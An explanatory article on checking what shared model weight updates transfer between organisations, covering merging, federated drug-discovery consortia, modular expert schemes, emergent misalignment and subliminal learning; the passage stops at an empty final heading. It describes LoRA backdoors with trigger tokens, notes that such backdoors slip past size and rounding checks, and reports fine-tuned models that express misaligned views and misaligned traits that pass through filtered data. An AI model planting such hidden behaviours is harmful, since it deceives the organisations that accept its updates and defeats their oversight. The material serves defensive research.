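# Verifying and controlling what a shared model weight update transfers between organisations

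## What is a weight update, and why would one organisation give one to another?

A weight update is the change that further training makes to the numbers inside a neural network. An organisation can train a model on its own material, subtract the starting numbers from the finishing ones, and send the difference to another organisation that holds the same starting model. The recipient adds the difference to its copy and then has the sender's model. Strangers exchange updates through public repositories, and drug companies use them to train shared models on data that they refuse to show each other. An update is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so an organisation that accepts one for a particular purpose cannot tell simply by reading it whether it serves that purpose and does nothing else.

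### Weights, fine-tuning and the difference between them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, often has billions of weights, most of them arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which is the model's error on a set of examples. Fine-tuning takes weights that someone has already trained and trains them further in the same way, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

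Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model, the one both parties hold, and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning. The weight update is

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

with the subtraction done entry by entry. If a weight stood at 0.310 before fine-tuning and 0.312 after, its entry in the update is 0.002. The recipient computes θ₀ + Δ and gets θ₁ back, apart from rounding. It follows that a sender who ships the whole fine-tuned model gives away exactly as much as one who ships only the difference, because anyone with the base model can work out either from the other.

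A full update has as many entries as the model itself. Many of the updates that people share take a much smaller form, the LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). The sender freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to it:

ΔW = BA

A has r rows, where r is the rank, and one column for each input to the layer. B has one row for each output and r columns. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, a rank-16 adapter needs 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers for each of A and B. The total is 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. If a model has 32 layers with four such matrices in each, an adapter covering all 128 matrices holds 16,777,216 numbers, as many as one of the matrices it modifies.

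The saving limits the variety of changes an adapter can make. The adapter first reduces the layer's 4096 input numbers to 16, so it can shift the layer's output along at most 16 directions. Even so small a file can hold much that the recipient would object to, because 16 directions in each of 128 matrices still provide a lot of capacity, and some of the most objectionable behaviours need very little of it. Rank-16 adapters were enough for the hidden behaviours that Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) planted for their experiments in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*.

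### Merging, and why both parties need the same base model

Merging combines several weight updates, or several models, into one set of weights by arithmetic. In its simplest form it is weighted addition:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Whoever merges the updates chooses the coefficients λ. Adding a single update with λ = 1 reproduces the sender's model, and λ = 0.5 applies half the change. Adding two updates with λ = 0.5 each gives the average of the two fine-tuned models.

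There is no obvious reason why the average of two working networks should be a working network. The survey by Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explains why it often is when the two share a base model. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape laid out over all possible weights. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so models that start from one base tend to stay in the same basin, and a straight line between them crosses no high ridge. For the average of two models the survey gives a bound:

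loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K is the limit on how quickly the slope of the landscape can change. The last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, so halving that distance reduces the worst possible penalty to a quarter.

Models trained separately from scratch are usually far apart, and they have a further problem. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, since one can shuffle them, adjust the connections on either side, and leave the network's function unchanged. Suppose that in one network the first unit responds to dates and the second to names, while another network has them the other way round. The average has two units that each respond weakly to both. With n units in each of L layers there are (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, and two networks trained apart have no reason to land on the same one. A shared base model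 settles the arrangement in advance, and fine-tuning tends to preserve it. Researchers have developed ways to match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging, so the requirement is not absolute, but an agreement to exchange updates would normally name the base model. (Some designs avoid averaging altogether: FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each contributor's part as a separate module.)

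These results all concern loss, which is the average error on the examples someone chose to test. A merged model can score well on all of them and still have learned something that none of them tests.

### Who exchanges updates

Hugging Face Hub is a public repository where anyone can post or download an adapter. The uploader and downloader need no contract and may not know each other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues treat this as a supply-chain problem, because a single malicious adapter with thousands of downloads could compromise many applications at once. They are concerned with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In their example, an adapter works normally until the input contains the meaningless token "cf", which makes the model print "HACKED". They also built adapters with a more natural trigger, the phrase "Important update:".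 Someone who tests such an adapter on everyday questions will probably notice nothing wrong.

Drug companies have stronger reasons to exchange weight updates, and more to protect. OpenFold3, an open counterpart to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. The companies have many more in their own files. Apheris, a Berlin firm, runs federated training for them, in which they share weight updates while their data stays where it is. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began the OpenFold3 project, and Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma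 Contributors* (2025) announced that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda would join them.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the five companies merged their model updates on a fixed schedule. They first agreed on a common format for their structures, and each company checked and prepared its own data on its own premises. Each then trained a copy of the model on 16 graphics processors inside its own environment. After every ten training steps, all five sent the changes in their copies to a central program, which combined them into the model used to start the next round. Each round had to wait for the slowest company, and the process lasted close to a month. An illustrative calculation in the same article puts one company's update at roughly 2 GB. The best-known rule for combining updates is federated averaging, which, in Apheris' description,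 simply averages the updates from the different sites.

The joint model was better than any a member could make alone, which is the reason to take part. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that fine-tuning on 20,167 private structures raised the share of high-quality predictions of how a protein and a molecule meet from 35.6% to 52.1% on 1,056 held-out test structures. The share of correctly placed molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. These figures come from the organiser itself, and the business magazine Inc. Russia pointed out that the work had not been peer reviewed and that outside researchers could not freely test the model.

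An earlier project of this kind, MELLODDY, was a European consortium of ten drug companies that ran from 2019 to 2022 and trained models to predict how small molecules act in laboratory tests. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* describes a newer project, a successor to OpenFold3 that aims to predict how tightly a molecule binds. Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026) reports on another newer project, a consortium for antibodies. This one is closer to a common dataset with restricted access, because Ginkgo Datapoints oversees production of the antibodies, tests them, and trains a model on the results inside Apheris' secure environment.

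| Project | Members | What they share | What stays private | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Updates to the network's common layers | Compounds, test results, each member's final layers | Ended in 2022 |
| Federated OpenFold3 | AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson, Takeda | Weight updates and the joint model | Protein structures | Complete |
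| AISB Bind | AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson | Weight updates and the joint model | Structures, binding measurements, screening results | Active; training start set for September 2026, final models expected in early 2027 |
| Antibody Developability Consortium | AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck, Takeda | Models trained on the full dataset | Raw antibody sequences, from other members | Begun; first dataset planned by early 2027 |

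The safeguards that Apheris lists for its structural biology network mostly protect the companies as senders. Data never leaves the company that owns it, the owner decides which computations may run on it, and testers attack the trained models to see whether private information leaks out. As recipients, the companies compare the joint model with their own models on private benchmarks to see whether it has become more accurate. Apheris describes no check on what else a partner's update may have taught the model. This gap may be tolerable for a model that outputs the positions of atoms, but it is much wider for a language model, which can produce anything that text can express.

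### Three meanings of "learned concept"

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its radiology reports and gives the resulting weight update to a second hospital. They agree that the update should transfer radiology vocabulary but no patient details, and that the model should still refuse the requests it refused before. These are three different requirements, and each needs a different test, although all three could naturally be described as limits on which "concepts" the model may learn.

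A concept can be a subject that the model knows. After the update, the model may be able to explain what "ground-glass opacity" means on a chest scan, which the second hospital wanted, or recall that a named patient had one in March, which the hospital did not want. Testers look for subjects by asking the model questions. A concept can also be a behaviour, such as a refusal to give out the dose of a controlled drug, a habit of writing in clipped notes, or a backdoor. To find a behaviour, testers have to put the model in the situation where it occurs.

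Finally, a concept can be an internal feature, meaning a pattern in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output). For example, one pattern might appear whenever a report mentions a collapsed lung. Researchers usually find such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a few active features from a very long list. They can often name a feature by looking at which inputs activate it. The method also works outside ordinary language. IBM's *AI in drug discovery* describes a study in which an MIT team applied it to a protein model and found features that matched real functions such as protein binding.

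An agreement written in terms of one of these puts few limits on the others. An update that makes the model refuse less often would not violate a list of permitted subjects, because refusing less often is not a subject. It may not require new knowledge either, since the base model may already have been able to answer. A model may memorise patients' names but never produce them in ordinary use, in which case it would pass a test of everyday behaviour. The base model probably already had a feature for "person with a diagnosis", so the update could attach new behaviour to that feature without creating a new one. A recipient who asks for radiology "and nothing else" therefore has to specify which kind of thing "else" refers to.

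### Four claims a recipient might want checked

The second hospital could ask for evidence of any of these:

- The file is the one that the sender released.
- The change stays within a drift bound, a stated limit on how large the update is or which weights it may touch.
- The update came from the stated training.
- The model has learned only the stated things.

Checking a file for tampering or damage in transit is routine. The sender computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, and signs it. The recipient recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. This check does not detect private information in the update, so a file containing patients' names would still pass.

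The recipient can check a drift bound itself because it has the base model. It lists the non-zero entries of the update to see which weights moved, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries to measure the size of the change. Size is a poor guide to content. For each of three base models, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 400 harmless adapters with 100 backdoored ones. Size alone separated the two groups with a score between 0.57 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other properties of the same weights did considerably better, but a drift bound does not measure them. Limiting which weights may move has a similar weakness, because the permitted weights can encode an unwanted behaviour as well as the wanted one.

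Evidence about the training would be more useful. A training proof, which lets the recipient check that an update came from a stated procedure and dataset, would expose a sender who had secretly added other material. But it would not show what the model learned from the stated dataset. The first hospital could prove that it trained only on its radiology reports, and the model could still have memorised details about the patients in them.

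The claim the second hospital cares about is that the model has learned only the stated things, and the other three claims do not establish it even if they are all true. The word "only" makes it hard to show. A few hundred well-chosen questions would give good evidence that the model has learned the vocabulary of radiology. To show that it has learned nothing else, someone would have to rule out every other subject and behaviour on every possible input, including inputs with a trigger known only to the sender. They would also have to compare the updated model with the base model, which already knew a great deal, to identify what the update changed.

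As of October 2026, there appears to be no established protocol for certifying which concepts a weight update carries. The closest methods come from separate lines of research and were mostly designed for other purposes, such as detecting backdoors, explaining what fine-tuning changes inside a model, or keeping training data secret.

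## What schemes have been proposed for exchanging updates whose content can be checked?

Version-control systems show which lines of a shared program a contributor has changed, so that maintainers can read those lines before accepting them. Researchers have proposed several similar schemes for model weights. These would let a recipient see which weights had changed or which organisation had contributed the changes, and often remove the contribution later. Finding out what the model has learned is much harder. Only one scheme has the sender list the concepts it is sending, and that scheme has had one small test.

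### Version control for weights

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel called for people to build models the way they build open-source software, with many scattered contributors continually improving a shared model. Today, one team usually trains a model and rarely updates it afterwards. To support the collaborative approach, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023), including Raffel, built *Git-Theta*, an extension of Git, the version-control system that most programmers use.

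Git-Theta compares each weight matrix and other block of a model separately, whereas Git's usual add-on for large files treats the model as a single file and can report only that two versions differ. If a contributor changes three matrices, Git-Theta stores those three and lists them as modified. When two contributors have changed the same block, the user can keep either version, restore the one they both started from, or average the two contributors' versions.

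Kandpal and colleagues tried this on T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained a LoRA adapter for one task, then fine-tuned separate copies of the result on two more tasks. Averaging the copies raised the score on one of those two tasks. Storing the adapter took 0.27 GB, compared with 11.4 GB using the standard add-on. Full fine-tuning saved much less space because it changes every block, so the list of changed blocks covers the whole model.

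A programmer can read a new line of code and work out what it does, but a recipient who sees that a matrix in layer 12 has changed can't tell what the change does, even if the list of changes is short. The tool is also designed to ignore tiny changes, which can come from rounding. If two versions of a block are less than 10⁻⁸ apart, it gives them the same fingerprint at least 99% of the time. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a change this small could still affect the model's predictions, and that ruling this out could require running the model on every kind of input it might receive. A cryptographic hash is therefore better for detecting tampering.

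In *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs*, Eric Chu called for a method that explains the difference between two models in terms a person can understand. The short note credits Raffel with developing the idea further. Two models with the same accuracy may have learned different things, which a leaderboard would not show. Chu's example is a model that trains on the news every day, with a separate adapter for each day or even each news outlet. Today's headlines should not change the probability that the model fills the gap in "A Platonic solid is a [MASK] regular polyhedron" with "convex". If each adapter records which weights it changes, software can easily detect where two of them overlap. Chu left open the harder question of what to do about the overlap, and he reported no experiments.

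### FlexOlmo: a separate module for each contributor

There is no general way to recover individual updates from their sum. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by keeping the contributions separate. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer of the network has several alternative processing blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts handle each token (a word or piece of a word). The experts replace the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. All the experts share the layer's attention block, which carries information between tokens.

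Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, build the shared model as follows:

1. An organiser trains a public model on open data and gives every contributor a copy.
2. Each contributor duplicates the feed-forward blocks, so that it has a public expert and a new one side by side. It freezes the public expert and the attention layers, and trains the new expert on its private data.
3. It also trains a vector, rᵢ, which tells the router what kind of input suits the new expert. The vector starts as the average of numerical summaries of some of the private documents.
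4. The contributor hands over the expert and the vector. Its data stays at home.
5. The organiser stacks everyone's vectors into one router. No one has to train the combined model on the pooled data.
6. To exclude a contributor later, the organiser deletes its expert and its vector.

When a token with internal representation x arrives, the router gives each expert the score rᵢ · x + bᵢ and picks the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is then

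y = Σ pᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ is the weight that the router derives from its score, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. The term bᵢ is negative for the private experts. During training each of them competes only with the public expert and never with the others, so the penalty stops them from winning too easily once they are all together.

Every expert learns to work with the same frozen public model, so the experts also work reasonably well with each other. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

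The full model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. It combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. Their full results show the average score rising from 42.4 to 52.4, which is about 24%, so the 41% presumably comes from averaging differently. The gain is large either way, and the model also beat the best earlier merging method by about 10%. However, the researchers only simulated the real situation, by holding all seven datasets themselves and treating them as private, and no hospital or publisher took part.

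The format's one firm guarantee to the recipient is that a contributor cannot alter the attention layers, because contributors supply only feed-forward blocks and router vectors. The recipient can enforce this drift bound by refusing any file that contains anything else.

Removal also works well. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. No other expert had trained on the news data, so deleting the module takes out its influence. (The optional final tuning of the router leaves a faint exception, since the data owner picks public texts for that step by their resemblance to the private ones.)

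But removing an expert removes its contribution without telling anyone what the expert knew. The name of a module describes the data that went into it, and the resulting abilities can be quite different, as some of the scores from Shi and colleagues show:

| Model | Maths | Code | Hard reasoning | General knowledge | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 35.7 | 55.9 | 76.0 |
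| Maths expert alone | 53.1 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 42.6 |
| Code expert alone | 6.0 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 45.1 |
| News expert alone | 2.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 36.4 | 77.7 |
| All eight experts | 48.5 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |

The maths expert learned to program about three-quarters as well as the code expert. A recipient that had agreed to accept only maths would also have received substantial coding ability. Nobody would object to that, but the researchers noticed it only because they had a coding test. A recipient can compare the model's results with and without an expert, but only on the tasks it thinks to try. If an expert contained a backdoor, the recipient would have no reason to delete that expert until someone came across the trigger.

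An expert can also reproduce pieces of the private text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for the maths expert alone and 0.7% for the combined model, compared with 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data. For sensitive material they recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result of training.

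### Smaller experts in Denmark, and experts for behaviour

Full-size experts need a lot of hardware to run. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how this became a problem for Danish Foundation Models, which develops open language models for Danish. Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies hold text that would help train such models but are not free to share it. FlexOlmo suited them in principle, but each new expert made the combined model too large for more of the project partners' machines.

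*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) turned most of the experts into adapters. It computed each private expert's weight update relative to the public expert, then used singular value decomposition to break each matrix in the update into rank-1 changes, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping the first r changes gives a rank-r adapter. The best model had 10.75 billion parameters and an average score of 47.18, while the version with full-size experts had 33.27 billion and scored 45.46.

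It is less clear how much of each expert's knowledge survived. Pirchert and colleagues chose each rank by how well the expert did on nine multiple-choice tests. The maths expert needed rank 2048, while the news expert did best at rank 1, which cut its size by 99.96%. Multiple-choice tests do not measure how well a model writes a news story, and the researchers did not repeat FlexOlmo's tests of news writing, poetry or coding. The tiny news expert may have scored well because it had lost most of its specialisation in news. The researchers, who worked independently of Ai2, used its existing experts and did not train new ones on Danish data, so the exchange between Danish institutions remains a plan.

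Compression leaves the recipient with a smaller file to examine, but that file is not necessarily safer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were able to fit backdoors into adapters of rank 16.

Most of FlexOlmo's experts add knowledge of a subject. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applies the modular approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse harmful requests. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), produced experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. The combined model scored 49.1 on average. Training one model on all the new data gave 47.8, or 50.5 if the developers also repeated an expensive earlier stage. When the researchers replaced the code expert with a better one, the coding score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than two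 points.

These results required dropping FlexOlmo's strictest rule, that the shared layers stay frozen. With those layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject, hardly better than a model with no such training. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised its score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, needed changes to the attention layers as well. BAR therefore lets each expert's training change the shared layers, then averages the different versions.

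This averaging weakens the guarantee that separate modules provided. Each contributor now affects layers that process every token, and deleting a contributor's expert leaves their share of the average in place. To remove that share, the organiser would have to keep everyone's original layers and recompute the average without that contributor's.

Morrison and colleagues also report an update that changed behaviour outside its stated subject. Adding only the maths expert raised the model's safety score from 51.3 to 69.5 and lowered its chat score from 48.9 to 43.4. The maths data probably did not cause the safety gain. At an earlier stage of training, a maths expert trained only on maths data scored 43.2 on safety, while one also trained on general instruction data scored 72.7. The researchers had added the general data so that the expert would not lose its other skills. In the earlier hospital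 example, such a change would breach the agreement even though the model became safer, because the recipient wanted its refusals to stay as they were.

Labels may become even less informative. In Ai2's newer EMO project, the experts develop their own specialities during training rather than being assigned subjects in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one covers.

### A packet of named concepts

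*Model-to-Model Knowledge Transmission (M2KT)* (Sorte, 2025) comes closest to an exchange in which the parties agree on concepts. The sender transmits a signed packet instead of weights. To build the packet, the sender starts from a list of concepts, such as "addition in symbolic arithmetic", and extracts a vector of activations for each one from its own model. The packet contains these vectors, maps of where the model's attention went, records of its reasoning steps, and details of which model produced the packet and when.

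The recipient verifies the signature and rejects the packet if the check fails. Two models generally represent the same idea by different vectors, so the recipient next trains a small translation layer, φ, to convert the sender's vectors into its own model's terms. The main quantity it minimises is

L = Σ ‖φ(cₖ) − sₖ‖²

where cₖ is the sender's vector for concept k and sₖ is the recipient's own vector for the same concept. The rest of the model stays mostly frozen. Finally, the recipient tests the model's performance and safety. If either has become worse, it restores the previous translation layer and marks the packet as unsafe.

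Sorte ran a preliminary test of the idea on language models. The sender's model had 7 billion parameters, the recipient's had 120 million, and the tasks were arithmetic and simple logic. With about 1,000 concept vectors, the small model reached 87% of the large model's accuracy. Ordinary distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's answers, reached 91% but needed about 150,000 examples. Sorte names neither the models nor the benchmarks and gives the results in one short table, so nobody else could repeat the experiment. Sorte did not test the safeguards and never sent a faulty or malicious packet to see whether the recipient would reject it.

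Another difficulty is that the formula needs a vector sₖ that already represents the concept in the recipient's model. A recipient that lacks the concept has no such vector to match, and the concepts it lacks are presumably the ones it wants. Sorte suggests that extra training could supply the missing vectors, but the recipient would then learn much of the concept from that training rather than from the update.

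The list of concepts also gives limited assurance, because the sender writes the labels and the signature does not prove that a vector labelled "addition" contains nothing else. The recipient has to test for other content itself, as it would with an ordinary weight update. Sorte identifies the hidden transfer of unwanted behaviours as an unsolved risk.

### In-Cell Learning: an update that comes out exactly

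A safety review or benchmark report describes one particular model file. Merging an update into the model produces a different file, which the old reports no longer describe. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to change a model's behaviour while keeping the original file exactly recoverable.

Their method depends on rounding. To save memory, developers often release models in which each weight takes up only 4 bits. The file then stores one of 16 codes for each weight, plus a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the nearest values the file can represent are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. A weight stored as 0.20 could move anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 and would still round back to 0.20. Liu and colleagues call this interval the weight's cell, and they train the update so that no weight leaves its cell:

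w = ŵ + M tanh(su)

Here ŵ is the stored value, u is the corresponding entry of a low-rank matrix like the one in a LoRA adapter, and s is a fixed multiplier. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can never move by more than M, which is set to fit inside the cell.

A sender would hand over the update as a separate file. The recipient could add it, round every weight again, and check that all the codes match the original release. To withdraw the update, it would subtract the file. (Liu and colleagues had in mind one operator who keeps a deployed model up to date, but two organisations could use the same procedure.)

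They tested the method on published 4-bit releases of Qwen3 and Gemma, two families of open models. The updated models could recall 83% to 99% of a set of real facts, and for six of the releases the researchers had confirmed beforehand that the model did not know those facts. In the largest test, on a model with 27 billion parameters, all 24 billion constrained weights rounded back to their original codes. The check failed in two long runs. In each, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth consecutive update.

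The room inside the cells also runs out. Over six updates to one model, the score on each newly learned task fell from 0.761 to 0.376. The operator can make more room by rounding the updated model to a new set of codes, but that creates a new file, which would need its own review. General ability also fell. By the end of one full sequence, scores on three of four standard tests had dropped by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on the fourth, a common-sense test called HellaSwag, had dropped by 13.7.

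Matching codes show the recipient that it can get the certified model back, but the recipient still has to test the updated model it is using. The updated model computes something different from the original, and Liu and colleagues do "not claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". They also point out that the method is not specific to facts, so the same space could hold a change in behaviour. A backdoor small enough to fit inside the cells would pass the check.

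A recipient who only needs exact removal can more simply keep any adapter as a separate file and apply it while the model runs, without ever merging it. The base model then stays untouched, as the researchers acknowledge. But their bound also limits the damage to unrelated abilities. In all sixteen runs where they could make the comparison and training had not broken down, confining the update to the cells reduced the model's error on unrelated text.

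### Leaving the knowledge with its owner

In all these exchanges, the recipient gets a copy of something and the sender can no longer control how it is used. OpenMined (2025), in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, argues instead for attribution-based control, in which users would decide which sources a model may draw on for an answer, and each source's owner would decide which answers to support.

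According to OpenMined, ordinary training makes it impossible to check what each source contributed, because it adds their updates together. A total of 7, for example, could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. OpenMined would therefore divide a model's knowledge in two. Grammar, logic and other things that appear in almost every source would go into a common core. Facts that come from one source would stay in a separate section, which the owner keeps on its own computers and the model consults over a network. To separate the two, OpenMined suggests differential privacy, which filters out information that only a few sources contain.

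This is a position paper, and OpenMined has not built or tested such a system. The proposal depends on three assumptions that OpenMined says still need evidence: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that it can divide the source-specific knowledge by owner, and that it can then combine the parts efficiently. FlexOlmo offers some evidence that knowledge can be divided by owner, since its experts are trained separately and can be removed cleanly, but anyone who has a FlexOlmo model has a copy of every expert in it.

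If the arrangement worked, the second hospital could see when an answer drew on the first hospital's reports, and could choose to exclude them. It would still not know whether the model had learned anything about individual patients from those reports. This would also be harder to find out, because the weights that might contain such information would be on the first hospital's computers.

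## Does an update carry more than its training data appears to teach?

Even if a sender shares its training data along with the update, a recipient who reads every example can still be wrong about what the model learned. Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to that task, and training on text written by another model can pass on traits that no reader would find in the text.

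### A narrow task with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer in the training set was code with a security hole, given without comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But in answers to questions unrelated to code, it also recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

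Betley and colleagues measured the change, which they call emergent misalignment, by asking the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers dropped answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

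Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison. The first learned from secure code, the second learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but with requests reworded so that the user asked for the security hole, for instance to teach a class. None of them became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third is the most informative comparison because only the code's apparent purpose had changed. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. A data sheet reading "6,000 examples of insecure code" would accurately describe both insecure-code datasets, even though they produce very different updates.

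The model trained on harmful requests complied with them but was otherwise fairly normal, while the model trained on insecure code usually kept refusing them. An update that causes emergent misalignment could therefore pass the second hospital's check that refusals had not changed.

A competent reviewer would probably have rejected the insecure code, but the effect is not confined to code. Betley and colleagues describe later work by other groups, in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. A reviewer without medical training could easily miss the bad medical advice. A few bad examples in a good dataset may do little, however. In one of the follow-up studies, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Most of the datasets were also at least partly artificial,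 and Betley and colleagues accept that their eight questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

Limiting the size of the update does not obviously help, since other researchers produced the effect with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. Stopping training early does not look promising either. When Betley and colleagues checked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps, misalignment began to show at around step 40 and then grew along with the model's skill at the task.

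Researchers who examined such models with a sparse autoencoder found one likely cause. Training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature, which they named a "toxic persona", and it became active on questions unrelated to code. The model learned to write insecure code partly by strengthening a feature that affects many other behaviours.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

With insecure code, a careful reader can at least see that something is wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that traits can pass through data in which there is nothing to see. Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and went as follows:

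1. They gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loved owls. They call this model the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and collected 30,000 replies.
3. They threw out every reply that broke the number format, which removed between 23% and 38%, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on those 10,000 replies. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
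5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The model answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction caused no comparable shift. The result held for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment, and when the teacher wrote short Python programs instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

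A liking for owls is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with a teacher that had emergent misalignment, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the insecure code described above. This time the filter also removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers in almost 10% of cases, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers then had the misaligned teacher write solutions to school maths problems. They discarded 56% of its output, removing wrong answers and anything that another model judged even slightly suspect. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

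A better filter would probably not have prevented the transfer. When Cloud and colleagues asked a model to identify the teacher's trait from the data, it did no better than chance. Putting the whole dataset in the model's prompt, instead of training on it, did not produce the preference either. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, which suggests that much of the signal was in their order.

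### Why the shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for expecting this when teacher and student start from the same weights. Call these θ₀, and suppose that fine-tuning moves the teacher a small distance ε in the direction Δ_T. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by roughly εJ(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction

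Δ_S ∝ ε · mean[ J(x)ᵀ J(x) ] Δ_T

where the mean runs over the training inputs. The dot product shows whether the two moves point the same way:

Δ_S · Δ_T ∝ ε · mean ‖J(x)Δ_T‖²

Because a mean of squares cannot be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to the teacher's step, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step made the teacher favour owls, one step of training the student to imitate it on number sequences will generally make the student favour owls slightly too.

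The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. Most of the gap between their outputs then predates the teacher's fine-tuning and obscures the small part due to the owls. Even with the same starting weights, the proof covers only a single small step on the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps, sampled text and a filter. The theorem helps explain the transfer, but it does not predict how much of a trait will pass.

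In a toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues built a small network for recognising handwritten digits and gave it 50 spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the normal outputs, then trained a student, starting from the teacher's initial weights, to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy without having seen a digit or a label. A student that started from different random weights did not, although some of the effect returned if it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

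Language models followed the same pattern. Students reliably picked up an animal preference from a teacher of the same model type, but generally not from a teacher of a different type. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two models share their starting weights.

### A disagreement about whether sharing is required

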